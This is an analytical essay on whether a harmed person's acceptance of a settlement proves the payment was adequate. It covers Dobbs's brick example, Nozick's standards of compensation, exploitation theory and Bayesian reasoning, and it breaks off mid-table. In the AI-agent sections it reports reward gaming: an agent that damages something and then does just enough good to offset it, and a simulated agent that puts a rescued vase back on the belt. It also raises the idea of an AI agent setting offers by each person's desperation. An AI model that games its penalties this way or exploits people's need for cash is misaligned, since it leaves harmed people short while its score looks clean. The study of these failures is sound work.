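# Whether a harmed party's acceptance of payment shows the compensation was adequate

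## Payments, releases and the meaning of adequate compensation

Compensation is payment for a loss. Usually whoever caused the loss, or their insurer, agrees on a sum with the harmed party, and the dispute ends without a trial. Acceptance may be a sign that the sum was adequate, since the person with the most reason to complain chose not to, but whether it is good evidence depends on what "adequate" means and what alternatives that person had.

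In *Conclusiveness of Personal Injury Settlements*, the law professor Dan Dobbs (1963) illustrates the standard case with a simple example. Don carelessly drops a brick on Patty's toe, leaving a painful bruise. The next day, Don's insurance adjuster offers her fifty dollars. She accepts and signs a paper giving up any claim she may have against Don. Later the injury turns out to be worse than she thought. Perhaps the brick broke her toe, or perhaps gangrene sets in and she needs an amputation (Dobbs took the amputation from a 1942 New York case). If Patty then asks for more money, the insurer produces the signed paper, which normally defeats her claim.

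Patty is the harmed party here, and Don and the insurer acting for him both count as the payer. Her agreement to take the fifty dollars is acceptance, with or without a signature, and the whole bargain is a settlement. The paper is a release, a signed agreement made after the harm that gives up further claims in return for payment. The payer's lawyers or insurers usually write it. Courts mostly treat a release as a contract, but they will undo one for fraud, undue pressure or certain other reasons. Dobbs reported that by 1963 the usual wording also covered unknown injuries and unexpected consequences, so Patty would have given up claims for the broken toe and the gangrene as well as the bruise.

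Signing a waiver before any harm occurs, as a new member of a climbing gym might, cannot be evidence that a payment was adequate, because the signer has not yet been injured or compensated.

### Three meanings of "adequate"

The American political philosopher Robert Nozick developed two of the relevant standards in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked why a society should forbid harmful acts at all instead of allowing them on condition that the victims are paid. He defined full compensation as whatever leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened. In economists' terms, the victim ends on at least as high an indifference curve, meaning in a position they rank at least as highly. Because this standard depends on the victim's own ranking, two people with the same broken toe may need different sums. "Adequate", without further qualification, means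 full compensation in this sense.

His other standard is market compensation, the price the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated for permission beforehand. Suppose $m$ is the least the victim would accept and $n$ is the most the other side would pay. A bargain is possible whenever $n \ge m$, and the price may fall anywhere between the two. Full compensation is $m$, the bottom of that range, so market compensation will usually be higher.

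A third standard is what a court would award. In Dobbs's hypothetical, a jury would give Patty $100 if she refused the $50 and went to trial. Adding two invented numbers to his example shows how the three standards can differ. Given the pain and the missed days, Patty would need at least $150 to consider herself as well off as before. Don was building a wall, and equipment to lower the bricks safely would have cost him $400. Full compensation is then $150. Market compensation is between $150 and $400, and would be $275 if the two split the gain evenly. The court's award is $100. The adjuster's offer of $50 is below all three.

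The gap between 150 and 275 matters because if Don may drop bricks as he pleases and pay only full compensation, he keeps the whole 250 dollars of gain and Patty keeps none. Nozick admitted that nobody has an acceptable theory of the just price within the range, but he thought that giving one side all the gain was unfair and arbitrary. He also argued that fear separates the two standards. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected 2,000 dollars may think the neighbour lucky. If the same person is told that their own arm may be broken next month for the same sum, they will spend the month afraid. A sum that looks fine in hindsight can therefore be far below what the person would have asked for in advance. Nozick thought it almost impossible to find the market figure in such cases without actually holding the negotiation.

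An award can be more or less than full compensation, because a court requires proof of fault and injury and fixes the sum at one date. If the gangrene appears after the verdict, Patty usually cannot return to court for more. Dobbs found this harsh but defensible because a trial, unlike the adjuster's visit the day after the accident, requires a medical examination and a serious effort to foresee what the injury will lead to. He noted that a judge approving a settlement for an injured child considers the likely proof of negligence on each side as well as the severity of the injury. A settlement that is fair by that test can be well below the loss if the case is weak. Nozick also raised, but put aside, the possibility that some injuries are beyond compensation. A jury can still award a sum for a lost foot even if no sum would make the victim indifferent to the loss.

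### What the outcome is compared with

Each of these sums is the difference between the outcome and a baseline situation. For full compensation, the baseline is Patty's life without the brick. For market compensation, it is her position if she had refused permission. A jury has to imagine her working life with an uninjured toe. None of these situations happened, so someone has to estimate them.

Nozick listed several ways in which the estimate can go wrong, and said he was ignoring most of them. He asked whether, if the victim's position was already improving or deteriorating, the comparison should be with where they stood or with where they were heading. He also asked whether it matters if the same loss would have happened anyway the next day, and whether the victim should be indifferent at the time of the act or at the time of payment, since wounds heal and a slow payer would gain from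 the delay. He did consider what the victim should do to limit the damage, and tentatively answered that the payer owes whatever loss a reasonably prudent victim would have suffered. If Patty ignores a festering toe that a prompt visit to a doctor would have saved, Don owes her for the bruise and the visit, but perhaps not for the amputation.

The same difficulty appears in attempts to define harm for machines. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, started from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They replaced "without it" by a chosen default action, such as giving a placebo or following ordinary clinical practice. In simplified form, the harm in a given case is

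$$h = \max\{0,\ U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\}$$

where $U$ is how well the person does by their own preferences. Harm and benefit get separate entries, and their main example shows why. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest; another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Recovery is 80 percent either way, but under the deadlier treatment one patient in ten dies who would have lived if left alone. An average cannot reveal that, and neither can a payment that is adequate on average.

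The formula does not specify whether a payment counts as part of the actual outcome. If the payment is counted, a large enough sum reduces the harm to zero. Otherwise, the harm remains and the payment is a separate benefit.

### An AI agent that may harm and then pay

The choice has practical consequences for AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little direct supervision. One way to constrain such an agent is a no-one-worse-off rule that lets it act only if nobody ends up worse off, counting any compensation paid. The rule permits more than a ban on harm does. An agent that books freight or trades on a company's behalf will sometimes harm strangers, so a flat ban could stop it from doing anything useful.

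Research on side effects contains a close relative. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, changed the reward of a learning agent so that it would take account of people who use the same environment after it has finished. In one version the agent's reward includes the term

$$\sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state of the world at the start, and $s'$ is the state the agent leaves it in. Each $V$ is a possible measure of how well others will do from a given state, and $P(V)$ is its probability. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward when it leaves others below their starting point and gains nothing for raising them above it. If each $V$ measures how well a different person will do, a gain to Bob cannot offset a loss to Alice.

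A gain to Alice can cancel a loss to Alice, though. In an example from the group's later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), walking on Alice's flowers costs her 20 points. Say that she began at 100. An agent that tramples the flowers and then does her 20 points of good ends with the same score on this term as one that walked round. Alamdari and colleagues saw this, and remarked in a parenthesis that the best course for the agent might be to cause damage and do just enough good to offset it. "Just enough" is the worrying part. The agent gets no credit for a margin of safety, so if good deeds cost it anything it will stop where its own estimate of her loss stops. If the estimate is 5 points too low, Alice is 5 points short and the agent's score does not register it. (Their term is also only a penalty, which the agent can accept if its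 task pays well enough. A no-one-worse-off rule is meant as a hard limit.)

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that using the starting state as a baseline can penalise an agent for changes it did not cause. One alternative baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Another, which the paper adopts, is what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step. A poorly chosen baseline can produce absurd behaviour. The Future of Life Institute described a simulated agent that was rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and penalised for its impact. The agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase's survival counted as a departure from what would have happened by default. The baseline also changes how much money is owed. A shop that was about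 to close anyway has lost much less if its loss is measured against what would have happened without the harm rather than against its starting state.

Lawyers distinguish a property rule, under which others need your consent before they touch what is yours, from a liability rule, under which they may go ahead as long as they pay for the loss. An agent that may harm and then pay treats people's claims as protected only by liability rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* observes that payment can compensate for a loss of welfare without undoing the wrong of using someone. This objection to letting an agent harm and then pay seems right, and no amount of money answers it. But it bears on whether an agent should have this permission, and an agent that has it still needs to pay the correct sum.

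When an agent harms someone and then pays compensation, a person or body, here called the overseer, has to check whether the payment was enough. No such check is needed when the agent avoids harm altogether. The check is easy in laboratory games. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes an experiment of 480 two-player games in which language-model agents can apologise and offer compensation. Each player's loss is a known number of penalty points, and the rules forbid an offer larger than the other side's penalty. Real losses have no preset value, and past cases offer little guidance on how to value AI-caused harms. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,060 recorded AI incidents and found that only 6 percent mentioned compensation. Their records came mostly from news reports, which would miss private payments, so the true share of incidents that led to compensation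 may be higher.

An agent could instead imagine the negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to simulate bargaining among the people affected and to ask what each would consent to if consulted. This comes close to guessing at market compensation, which Nozick expected to be highly inaccurate, and the guess is still the agent's own. A real person's "yes" looks very attractive by comparison, because it takes the overseer no effort to collect and comes from the person who knows the loss firsthand.

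### The argument from acceptance

One of Dobbs's reasons for courts to leave settlements alone was a "strong suspicion" that a plaintiff who assessed his own injury and took money for it got the assessment right the first time, and that his first thoughts were more honest or realistic than his later ones. His other reasons were that both sides need to plan and that witnesses forget or move away. Those reasons would apply even to a settlement that was far too low, so only the suspicion bears on adequacy. Similar reasoning came up over the offers that British sub-postmasters accepted from the Post Office after its faulty Horizon software had shown false shortfalls in their accounts.

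Spelled out, the inference from acceptance has three premises:

1. The harmed party weighed the payment against the loss itself.
2. They knew what the loss was and what they could claim for it.
3. They had the time and the freedom to judge.

From these it follows that the payment was worth at least as much to them as the loss.

If all three hold, the reasoning is sound. Suppose Patty knows that the toe has caused her 150 dollars' worth of trouble, compares the offer with that figure, and is not being hurried. She would turn down 149 dollars, so if she accepts, an observer who knows nothing about the injury can infer that the offer was at least 150. In Dobbs's story, though, she did not know what was wrong with the toe, and the adjuster came the next day. Premise 1 is the easiest to overlook, but handing back the fifty dollars would not have given Patty an uninjured foot.

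Even when the argument works, it shows only that the harmed party was fully compensated. A well-informed Patty who accepts 160 dollars has covered her loss and received more than the jury's figure, but she may still have 115 dollars less than an even split would have given her beforehand. If a premise fails, that does not prove the payer underpaid. Fifty dollars might have been generous if the bruise had healed within a week, but her acceptance would not have shown that.

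## Giving up a claim and proving its value

A harmed party who accepts a payment may give up her claim, and she may also give others a reason to believe that the payment covered her loss. Either can happen without the other. The two are easy to confuse because a signed release settles whether the payer owes anything more, which can seem to show that the payer has paid enough.

A person who gives up a claim is exercising a power. In *When Consent Doesn't Work*, Hyams (2011) describes consent as an act by which people change their own rights and the duties that go with them. People can do this by signing a contract or by keeping quiet when a chairperson asks for objections. When Patty signs the adjuster's paper, Don's duty to compensate her ends because she has the power to end it, whether or not she has any opinion about what a bruised toe is worth.

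Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation’s grounding problem*, gives an everyday example of the same power. He had an old smartwatch that would have sold online for about 75 dollars. He thought of selling it to a neighbour for 20, but his partner found that a little greedy, and he gave it away. Because he owned the watch, he could sell it at either price or give it away, and the neighbour would own it just as fully in each case. The fact that he gave it away doesn't show that it was worthless.

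People can give up claims in the same way. Suppose a man backs his van into his sister's garden wall and does 4,000 pounds of damage. She accepts one pound and signs a release because she would rather stay on good terms with him than sue. She has given up her claim, but the payment is no evidence of what the damage was worth. Now suppose Patty takes 160 dollars, says it more than covers her trouble, and refuses to sign anything. She has not released her claim, but if she knew how badly her toe was hurt, she has given good evidence that 160 dollars was enough. Finally, suppose a driver crushes a fifteen-year-old's bicycle. She had been trying to sell it for 150 pounds and happily accepts 200. A court might well refuse to hold a child to a release, but her acceptance is still excellent evidence of what she had lost.

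Hillel Steiner, another philosopher who writes on exploitation, draws a distinction that shows why low payments are so hard to interpret. As Ferguson reports it, a seller who takes 20 dollars for a 75-dollar watch may be conferring a benefit, in which case she would not want more, or getting a bad deal, in which case she would gladly take more. The two cases have the same terms but differ in how she would have responded to a higher offer, which nobody made.

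### The case for trusting acceptance

The best reason to trust a harmed party's acceptance is that full compensation depends on her own preferences, which nobody else can inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates the point with the sale of a used television. The seller would accept 50 dollars or more, the buyer would pay up to 100, and they agree on 75. Each gains 25 dollars by their own valuation. Neither valuation is the correct one, and an appraiser could not discover either by examining the television.

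Courts have the same difficulty with injuries. Hyams notes that they use market value where a market exists, and that for bodily harm they rely on standard figures based on what would return an average person to the same indifference curve. An amateur violinist who loses the use of a finger has lost something she values more than the average person does. Her acceptance of a payment therefore seems to be better evidence of adequate compensation than the standard figure, at least if she was comparing the money with the finger. Acceptance is even stronger evidence if welfare consists only in getting what one prefers. Ferguson observes that, on this view, a deal benefits a person who consents to it unless she is mistaken about her own preferences.

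Another worry is paternalism, which means overruling someone's decision for her own sake. A woman who has taken 5,000 pounds for a wrecked car and wants to get on with her life may reasonably resent an official who tells her she should have held out for more. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that paternalism cannot justify blocking a deal that helps someone if blocking it will not get her a better one. The entry allows that there may be a case for stepping in when a person knows enough to accept only deals that are better than no deal, but does not know that better terms are available.

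Finally, settlement usually benefits both sides. In Dobbs's example, a jury would award Patty 100 dollars. If a trial would cost each side 30 dollars, she would keep 70 and the insurer would pay 130 in total, so any settlement between those figures would leave both better off than a trial. An official who forbade such settlements would make both poorer.

These are good reasons to let people settle and to leave most settlements standing, but they are much weaker reasons to believe that the payments were adequate. Every figure in the range from 70 to 130 dollars is below the 150 that Patty needs, so a settlement can benefit both sides and still leave her short. The charge of paternalism applies to interference, and forming a belief interferes with nobody. An auditor who concludes that the car owner received 2,000 pounds too little has not overruled her. Even an auditor who makes the payer send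 her another 2,000 takes away nothing she chose, though payers who expect this may become less willing to settle. Only the harmed party's knowledge of her own loss bears directly on adequacy, and it supports inferring adequacy from her acceptance to the extent that she had that knowledge and used it in deciding.

### Valid consent and informative consent

Philosophers and lawyers usually count consent as valid when the person was competent, had the relevant information and acted voluntarily. These conditions only partly match the premises needed to infer adequacy from acceptance, but they are similar enough that someone who has established valid consent may also conclude that the payment was enough.

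Competence is the ability to make a reasoned decision, which a person may lack because of youth, psychosis or drink. How much competence a decision requires depends on the stakes. In an example from Hyams, a little girl is competent to buy a chocolate mouse but not to agree to surgery. By the same reasoning, a patient groggy from painkillers might be competent to accept 20 pounds for a torn coat but not to give up a claim for a spinal injury.

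People disagree about how much information valid consent requires. Some hold that neither side owes the other even the truth, except about claims they have explicitly guaranteed. A more common view is that each side may keep quiet but may not mislead. The most demanding view is that each side must pass on relevant facts that they have or could reasonably obtain. Hyams sets out all three views without choosing between them. If the insurer's doctor suspects a fracture and the adjuster does not mention it, Patty's consent is invalid only on the most demanding view.

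Voluntariness fails most clearly under threat. Ferguson uses an account of coercion that goes back to Nozick, in which one person coerces another by credibly threatening to do something morally impermissible. He treats pressure separately. A new PhD with two job offers and a few weeks to choose is under pressure, but her consent is probably valid. If one department had demanded an answer on the spot, her consent might not have been valid, because extreme pressure can lead people to make mistakes they later regret.

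The main difference between valid consent and informative consent is that validity often depends on who is to blame for the person's ignorance. We tend to treat consent as void if someone deliberately withheld information from her, but not if her ignorance was her own fault. Hyams points out that the source of the ignorance hardly affects how likely she is to decide badly. He is arguing that paternalism cannot explain the rules of consent, but the point matters just as much when consent is used as evidence. Suppose that on the day after the accident neither Patty nor the insurer could have known that her toe was broken. Her consent may then be valid, but an observer learns no more from it about the cost of a broken toe than if the adjuster had hidden an X-ray from her.

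People with few options are no more likely than anyone else to choose badly among them. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) describes a worker who is offered a full-time job at a wage too low to cover food and shelter. He correctly concludes that the job is his best option, but he has compared it only with his alternatives, and the wage is still too low to live on.

### Unfair bargains that both sides accept

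Faraci's case of the worker is part of a long debate about exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. Exploitation is puzzling when the exploited person gains. In a standard example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert 1,000 dollars for a bottle of water. The hiker values her life at more than 1,000 dollars, so she is better off than if the seller had never turned up, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price.

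Alan Wertheimer and Matt Zwolinski hold that a bargain can be unfair even when the consent is valid. For Wertheimer, the fair price is the one that would emerge in a hypothetical competitive market free of undue pressure and of gaps in what each side knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises some doubts about this standard. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and nobody has treated her unfairly. There is also no competitive market in permission to drop bricks on people, so the standard would be hard to apply to Patty. Still, it tests the price itself, so a signature cannot show that the price meets it.

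Zwolinski (2018), in *Exploitation and Consent*, argues that an exchange can be exploitative without any defect in consent, and that coercion or ignorance does not necessarily make an exchange exploitative. Elsewhere he describes a rescuer who demands a stranded traveller's entire net worth. He thinks the terms make this wrong, whatever the history behind it. By contrast, a contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after an arson attack profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone.

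On both views, an observer judging whether a payment was fair has to look at the payment itself, not at how much the person gained from the deal. If the hiker values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9 percent of the total gain from buying the water and may be overjoyed. A harmed party who needs rent money tonight may be just as pleased with fifty dollars.

Some defenders of such bargains rely on the non-worseness claim. It holds that if a seller has the right not to sell, then selling cannot be morally worse than not selling, provided the deal is consensual, benefits both sides and harms nobody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of the claim because it would excuse a good deal of price gouging.

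Ferguson defends many of the same bargains without relying on this claim. He grants that unfair terms are wrong unless something cancels the wrong, and argues that valid consent does cancel it. On one theory of rights, holding a right consists in having the authority to demand or waive its enforcement, so there can be no right to fair terms that its holder cannot waive. On another, rights protect people's interests. A supporter of that theory could say that workers have a right to fair pay that they cannot sign away, as with a minimum wage. Ferguson replies that an underpaid job serves the worker's interests better than no job. If her interests do not entitle her to a job offer, it is hard to see how they could make it wrong to offer her a job that is better than none.

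He also points out that we let adults buy cigarettes and lottery tickets, which tend to leave them worse off, and that we let them work for free. If a person can validly give her labour away or sell it at a fair price, he sees no reason why she cannot validly sell it at an unfair price between zero and the fair price. His example is a tenured academic who takes a badly paid side job to fund her photography. She does not need the money and she understands the terms, so the low pay does not make the choice any less her own.

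This argument is persuasive about the photographer but less so about compensation, because Ferguson assumes that the employer had no duty to hire anyone, while a payer who has wrongfully injured someone normally has a duty to compensate her. If Don says "take fifty dollars or get nothing", he is threatening to break that duty. On Ferguson's own account this is coercion, just like leaving someone in a snowstorm unless she pays an extortionate price for rescue. "Take fifty dollars or let a court decide" is different, since a payer who honestly disputes the amount does nothing wrong by asking a judge to set it. So the argument applies better to payers who honestly dispute the amount than to those who know roughly what they owe and refuse to pay it.

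Even where the argument works, it shows only that the payer did no wrong in striking the bargain, not that the compensation was adequate. Theorists of exploitation compare a deal with having no deal, but the baseline for full compensation is life without the harm. Patty can validly agree to $50, and Don can be blameless in offering it, even though she is still $100 short of full compensation.

Hyams places stricter limits on what consent can legitimise. He holds that consent is invalid when it results from a violation of someone's rights or the threat of one. If I push you into a hole and then demand a million pounds to lower a rope, your agreement does not entitle me to the money. He derives this from the principles that wrongdoers should not gain from violating people's rights and that victims should not lose from it. Giving up a right is a loss, and the simplest way to cancel that loss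 is to treat the consent as void.

Without a further condition, this would void every release for a wrongful injury, since there would be nothing to release without the injury. Hyams avoids that result by requiring that the violation leave the person with no reasonable alternative to consenting, though he calls this the most plausible answer rather than a settled one. Paying 40 pounds to stop someone from stealing 50 meets the condition. Paying 100 pounds to stop the same theft does not obviously meet it, since putting up with the theft would be more reasonable. A harmed party with savings and a lawyer can reasonably turn down a low offer and press her claim, so her release stands. Someone whom the injury has put out of work, and who will lose her home next month, is much closer to the person in the hole.

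If a release is void on these grounds, the harmed party gets her claim back, but the payment was not necessarily too small. In a footnote, Hyams considers a victim who benefits overall from consent that a violation produced, and suggests that perhaps such consent should stand. He expects this to be extremely rare, because no wrongdoer would have a motive to bring it about. That reasoning does not apply to accidents, since a careless driver never planned to profit from the collision and may well overpay to settle the matter.

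### How strong the evidence is

Acceptance may be evidence that an offer was adequate even when it does not prove it. Suppose that 100 of 200 offers are adequate and that harmed parties accept 95 of those. If they also accept 10 of the inadequate offers, then 95 of the 105 accepted offers are adequate, or about 90 percent. If they accept 80 of the inadequate offers, then 95 of the 175 accepted offers are adequate, or about 54 percent. Both figures are higher than the 50 percent of all offers that are adequate.

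The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds reads

$$\frac{P(\text{adequate}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{inadequate}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{P(\text{adequate})}{P(\text{inadequate})}\times\frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{adequate})}{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{inadequate})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which people accept adequate offers divided by the rate at which they accept inadequate ones. It measures how much an acceptance should change an observer's initial belief about whether the offer was adequate. In the example it is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 in the favourable case and 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, in the unfavourable one. A ratio of 1 would mean that acceptance is not evidence either way. The table keeps acceptance of adequate offers at 95 percent and varies the rest. The percentages are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

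| Share of inadequate offers that people accept | Likelihood ratio | Probability of adequacy after acceptance, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 70% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 76% | 44% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 32% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 23% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 50% | 20% |

The value of acceptance as evidence depends almost entirely on how often people accept inadequate offers. If harmed parties accepted every adequate offer instead of 95 percent of them, the 54 percent would rise only to 56. Knowing that people take good offers therefore helps less than knowing whether this person would also have accepted too little. If all three premises of the inference from acceptance held without exception, nobody would accept an inadequate offer, the ratio would be infinite, and acceptance would prove the payment adequate. Dobbs's "strong suspicion" that plaintiffs get their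 own injuries right the first time is a guess that the ratio is high.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of someone who would accept a low price. A thief has burgled a traveller's hotel room and left her only her phone. With time she could sell it for as much as 1,000 dollars, but she needs cash now and can find only one buyer, so she would take anything over 100. If she sells it for 150, the sale shows only that she preferred 150 dollars to the phone that evening, because she would have accepted that price whether or not the phone was worth more.

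Harmed parties accept too little for many reasons, some of them respectable. The sister with the garden wall is one of these people, as are those who misjudged their injuries or could not afford to wait. Her consent was valid and generous, but each case like hers lowers the ratio. The payer also affects the ratio. A payer who can guess the smallest sum each person would take, rather than refuse and pursue their next best option, has no reason to offer less, so nearly everyone accepts whether or not the payment is adequate.

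Where people accept most inadequate offers, a refusal is more informative than an acceptance. With the 80 percent figure and even starting odds, an acceptance raises the probability of adequacy from 50 percent to about 54, while a refusal lowers it to 20. This calculation is too simple because it treats adequacy as all or nothing. Someone with a rough idea of her loss may turn down a very low offer but accept one that is 10 percent short. Her acceptance is decent evidence that the payment was not far too low, but poor evidence that it covered the whole loss.

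Acceptances from many people may be little more evidence than one acceptance if the people did not decide independently. Suppose a payer uses one formula for everybody, so that its offers are either all adequate or all inadequate, and ten people accept. If each decided independently, the ratio of 1.19 for each acceptance compounds to about 5.6, which raises the probability that the offers were adequate from 50 to 85 percent. But if all ten accepted because they had read in the same leaflet that no higher offer was possible, their acceptances are little more evidence than one.

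## Bargaining power and the choice a harmed person faces

How often people accept too little depends on what they would get by refusing. Refusing a payment cannot undo the loss, so a harmed person chooses between the payment and her next best option, which is usually a lawsuit or nothing. Her acceptance therefore doesn't show that she weighed the payment against the loss itself, which is the first premise of the inference from acceptance.

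If Patty has an 80 percent chance of winning her 100 dollars from a jury, and going to court costs 30 dollars, refusing the adjuster's offer is worth an average of 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 dollars to her. Even if she knew everything about her toe injury and needed 150 dollars for it, accepting 50 dollars would leave her no worse off on average than refusing.

### The smallest payment worth accepting

A harmed party's acceptance threshold is the smallest payment she would take rather than pursue her next best option. In *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, Shavell (2003) calculates it as the amount a claimant expects to win at trial minus her trial costs. In his example, a claimant who has a 70 percent chance of winning 100,000 dollars and would spend 20,000 dollars on the trial would accept a settlement of at least 50,000 dollars.

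This calculation leaves out delay. An award that arrives in three years is worth less than the same award today, so a fuller formula is

$$T = p\,d\,J - c$$

where $T$ is the threshold, $p$ is her chance of winning, $J$ is the award, $c$ is the cost of claiming (which she pays at the start, for simplicity), and $d$ is today's value of a dollar that arrives when the case ends. If she discounts the future at a yearly rate $r$ and the case takes $t$ years, then $d = 1/(1+r)^t$.

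Two hypothetical women, Helen and Rosa, have each lost 100,000 dollars. Each has a 60 percent chance of winning that full amount in court, and a case would take three years and cost 15,000 dollars. Helen discounts future money at 5 percent a year, the rate her savings earn. Rosa discounts it at 25 percent, the rate on the credit card she is living on. Helen's threshold for accepting a settlement is about 36,800 dollars and Rosa's is about 15,700.

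| | Helen (5% a year) | Rosa (25% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, and award if she wins | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reduction for the chance of losing the case | −40,000 | −40,000 |
| Reduction for the three-year wait | −8,170 | −29,280 |
| Cost of claiming | −15,000 | −15,000 |
| Acceptance threshold | 36,830 | 15,720 |

These figures apply if neither woman minds risk. Shavell points out that a trial is risky, which makes settlement more attractive to anyone who dislikes risk, so a cautious person would accept even less.

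The loss affects the threshold only through $J$, the sum a court would award for it. Suppose a court would award the standard 100,000 dollars for a ruined finger. An amateur violinist would need 300,000 to be as well off as before, and someone who plays no instrument would need 80,000. If both have Helen's savings and her chances in court, both have a threshold of 36,830 and will accept 40,000. The violinist knows what the finger was worth to her, but her acceptance doesn't reveal it, because that knowledge doesn't affect what she would get by refusing.

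Acceptance proves that a payment was adequate only if the threshold is at least as high as the loss. It would be if the claim were certain to succeed, cost nothing to pursue, paid out at once, and yielded an award equal to the loss as the harmed party values it. If the claim is uncertain, costly or slow, the award has to exceed the loss to make up for it. With the figures above, a court would have to award Helen about 222,000 dollars for her 100,000-dollar loss, and Rosa about 374,000, before either would refuse anything less than full compensation.

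An observer who knows the other figures can still infer from the formula that someone who accepts a payment $s$ expected an award of at most $(s+c)/(pd)$. If Helen accepts 40,000 dollars, she expected an award of at most about 106,000. If Rosa accepts the same sum, the limit is about 179,000. Rosa's acceptance therefore rules out a very large award, but her loss could still be several times the payment.

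All this assumes that the person who decides is also the person who bore the loss. *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) points out that lawyers and insurers may agree to terms that suit them better than they suit their clients. It cites a 1980 federal appeals case in which the court held a man to his attorney's settlement offer merely because he had told the attorney to look into settling. Similarly, a chief executive may settle a company's claim to keep his own management decisions out of the newspapers, even if the shareholders would have gained from a trial, so his acceptance is evidence about his own alternatives rather than the shareholders'.

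### Shortage of cash

Rosa and Helen have the same losses and evidence, but Rosa would accept $21,110 less than Helen, only because Rosa needs money now.

Fiss thought that poverty lowers settlements in three ways. A poor claimant may be unable to gather the information needed to predict what a court would do. She may need money so badly that she will take less than the ordinary present value of the judgment. And she may be unable to pay for a case, particularly if the other side runs up her expenses with demands for documents and other procedural moves. The 25 percent discount rate represents only Rosa's need for money now. If she cannot find 15,000 dollars to start a case, she cannot sue, and her threshold is zero rather than 15,720 dollars.

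Fiss reasoned from how bargaining works and did not measure how much less poor claimants receive. The size of Rosa's disadvantage depends on the assumed discount rate. At 10 percent a year, her threshold would be about $30,100, much closer to Helen's.

Open Casebook's *Review Problem*, an exercise for law students, describes a real case in which a man who needed cash took a payment he thought too small. A collision in Guam in 1982 wrecked Vicente Morta's six-year-old Mazda and knocked him unconscious. The other driver's insurer sent a claims adjuster, who acknowledged that the driver was liable and offered $1,000 for everything. By Morta's account, this included $300 for the car, $250 for lost work and $200-odd for his injuries. Morta believed the car alone was worth $2,000, but he had bills to pay and the adjuster would not go higher, so he took the money and signed a release.

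Morta concluded that the payment was half of what he had lost on the car alone, and he accepted it anyway. An observer who saw only the signed release would have wrongly inferred that he thought the offer was adequate. His account comes from testimony he gave while suing the insurer over a brain injury that emerged after he signed, so he had a motive to stress his reluctance. Still, a claimant with no bills to pay would have had much less reason to sign.

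One common remedy is the contingent fee, under which a lawyer takes a share of the award and charges nothing if the case fails. If the share is one third and Rosa pays no other costs, her threshold rises from 15,720 dollars to 20,480. Helen's falls slightly, to about 34,550. Fiss argued that contingent fees only transfer the power to exploit a poor claimant from the defendant to the lawyer, and that lawyers offer them only for certain kinds of case, such as personal injury. The first objection seems too harsh, since Rosa is nearly 5,000 dollars better off if she can find a lawyer on these terms. But she may not find one. Her lawyer would put in 15,000 dollars' worth of work now for an expected fee of 20,000 in three years, which is worth about 17,300 today at 5 percent. If her claim were for 80,000 dollars and took as much work, the lawyer would expect to lose money.

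Thresholds also change as a case goes on. Suppose Rosa manages to get through two years of litigation, has spent 10,000 of the 15,000 dollars, and is now one year from the award. The money already spent no longer affects her decision because settling will not bring it back. Her threshold is now 0.6 × 100,000 / 1.25 − 5,000 = 43,000 dollars, nearly three times what it was at the start. Her loss and her chance of winning have not changed. But she would now refuse an offer of 20,000 dollars that she would have accepted in the first week, so a payer who knows this will want to make the offer early.

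John Locke thought it wrong to set a price by one person's distress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a merchant could charge the going price for corn even when famine had driven it up, as long as the buyers could afford it. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. A payer who offers Helen 37,000 dollars and Rosa 16,000 for the same loss and claim is doing much the same thing, except that he pays the person in distress less instead of charging her more. The comparison is imperfect because injuries have no going price, but Helen's threshold at least shows what the claim is worth to someone who can wait. An insurance adjuster would have to guess how desperate each person was, but an AI agent with enough data might be able to set every offer according to the person's desperation.

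### Dividing the bargaining range

The threshold is the bottom of the range of possible settlements. The top is the most the payer would pay to avoid a trial, which is the discounted award he expects to lose plus his own trial costs. If he also puts Helen's or Rosa's chance of winning at 60 percent, discounts at 5 percent and would spend 20,000 dollars on a trial, his maximum is 51,830 + 20,000 = 71,830 dollars.

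There is not always a range of settlements that both sides would accept. In Shavell's example, the claimant would accept as little as 50,000 dollars. The defendant thinks she has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a trial would cost him 25,000, so he would pay up to 75,000 and they can settle. If he thought her chance was 20 percent, he would pay at most 45,000 and they would go to court. In general, the two can settle if her estimate of the expected award does not exceed his by more than their combined trial costs.

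Where a range does exist, the size of the payment depends on how the two sides bargain. The table shows three possibilities.

| | Helen | Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| The payer makes a single final offer | 36,830 | 15,720 |
| They split the gain from settling equally | 54,330 | 43,775 |
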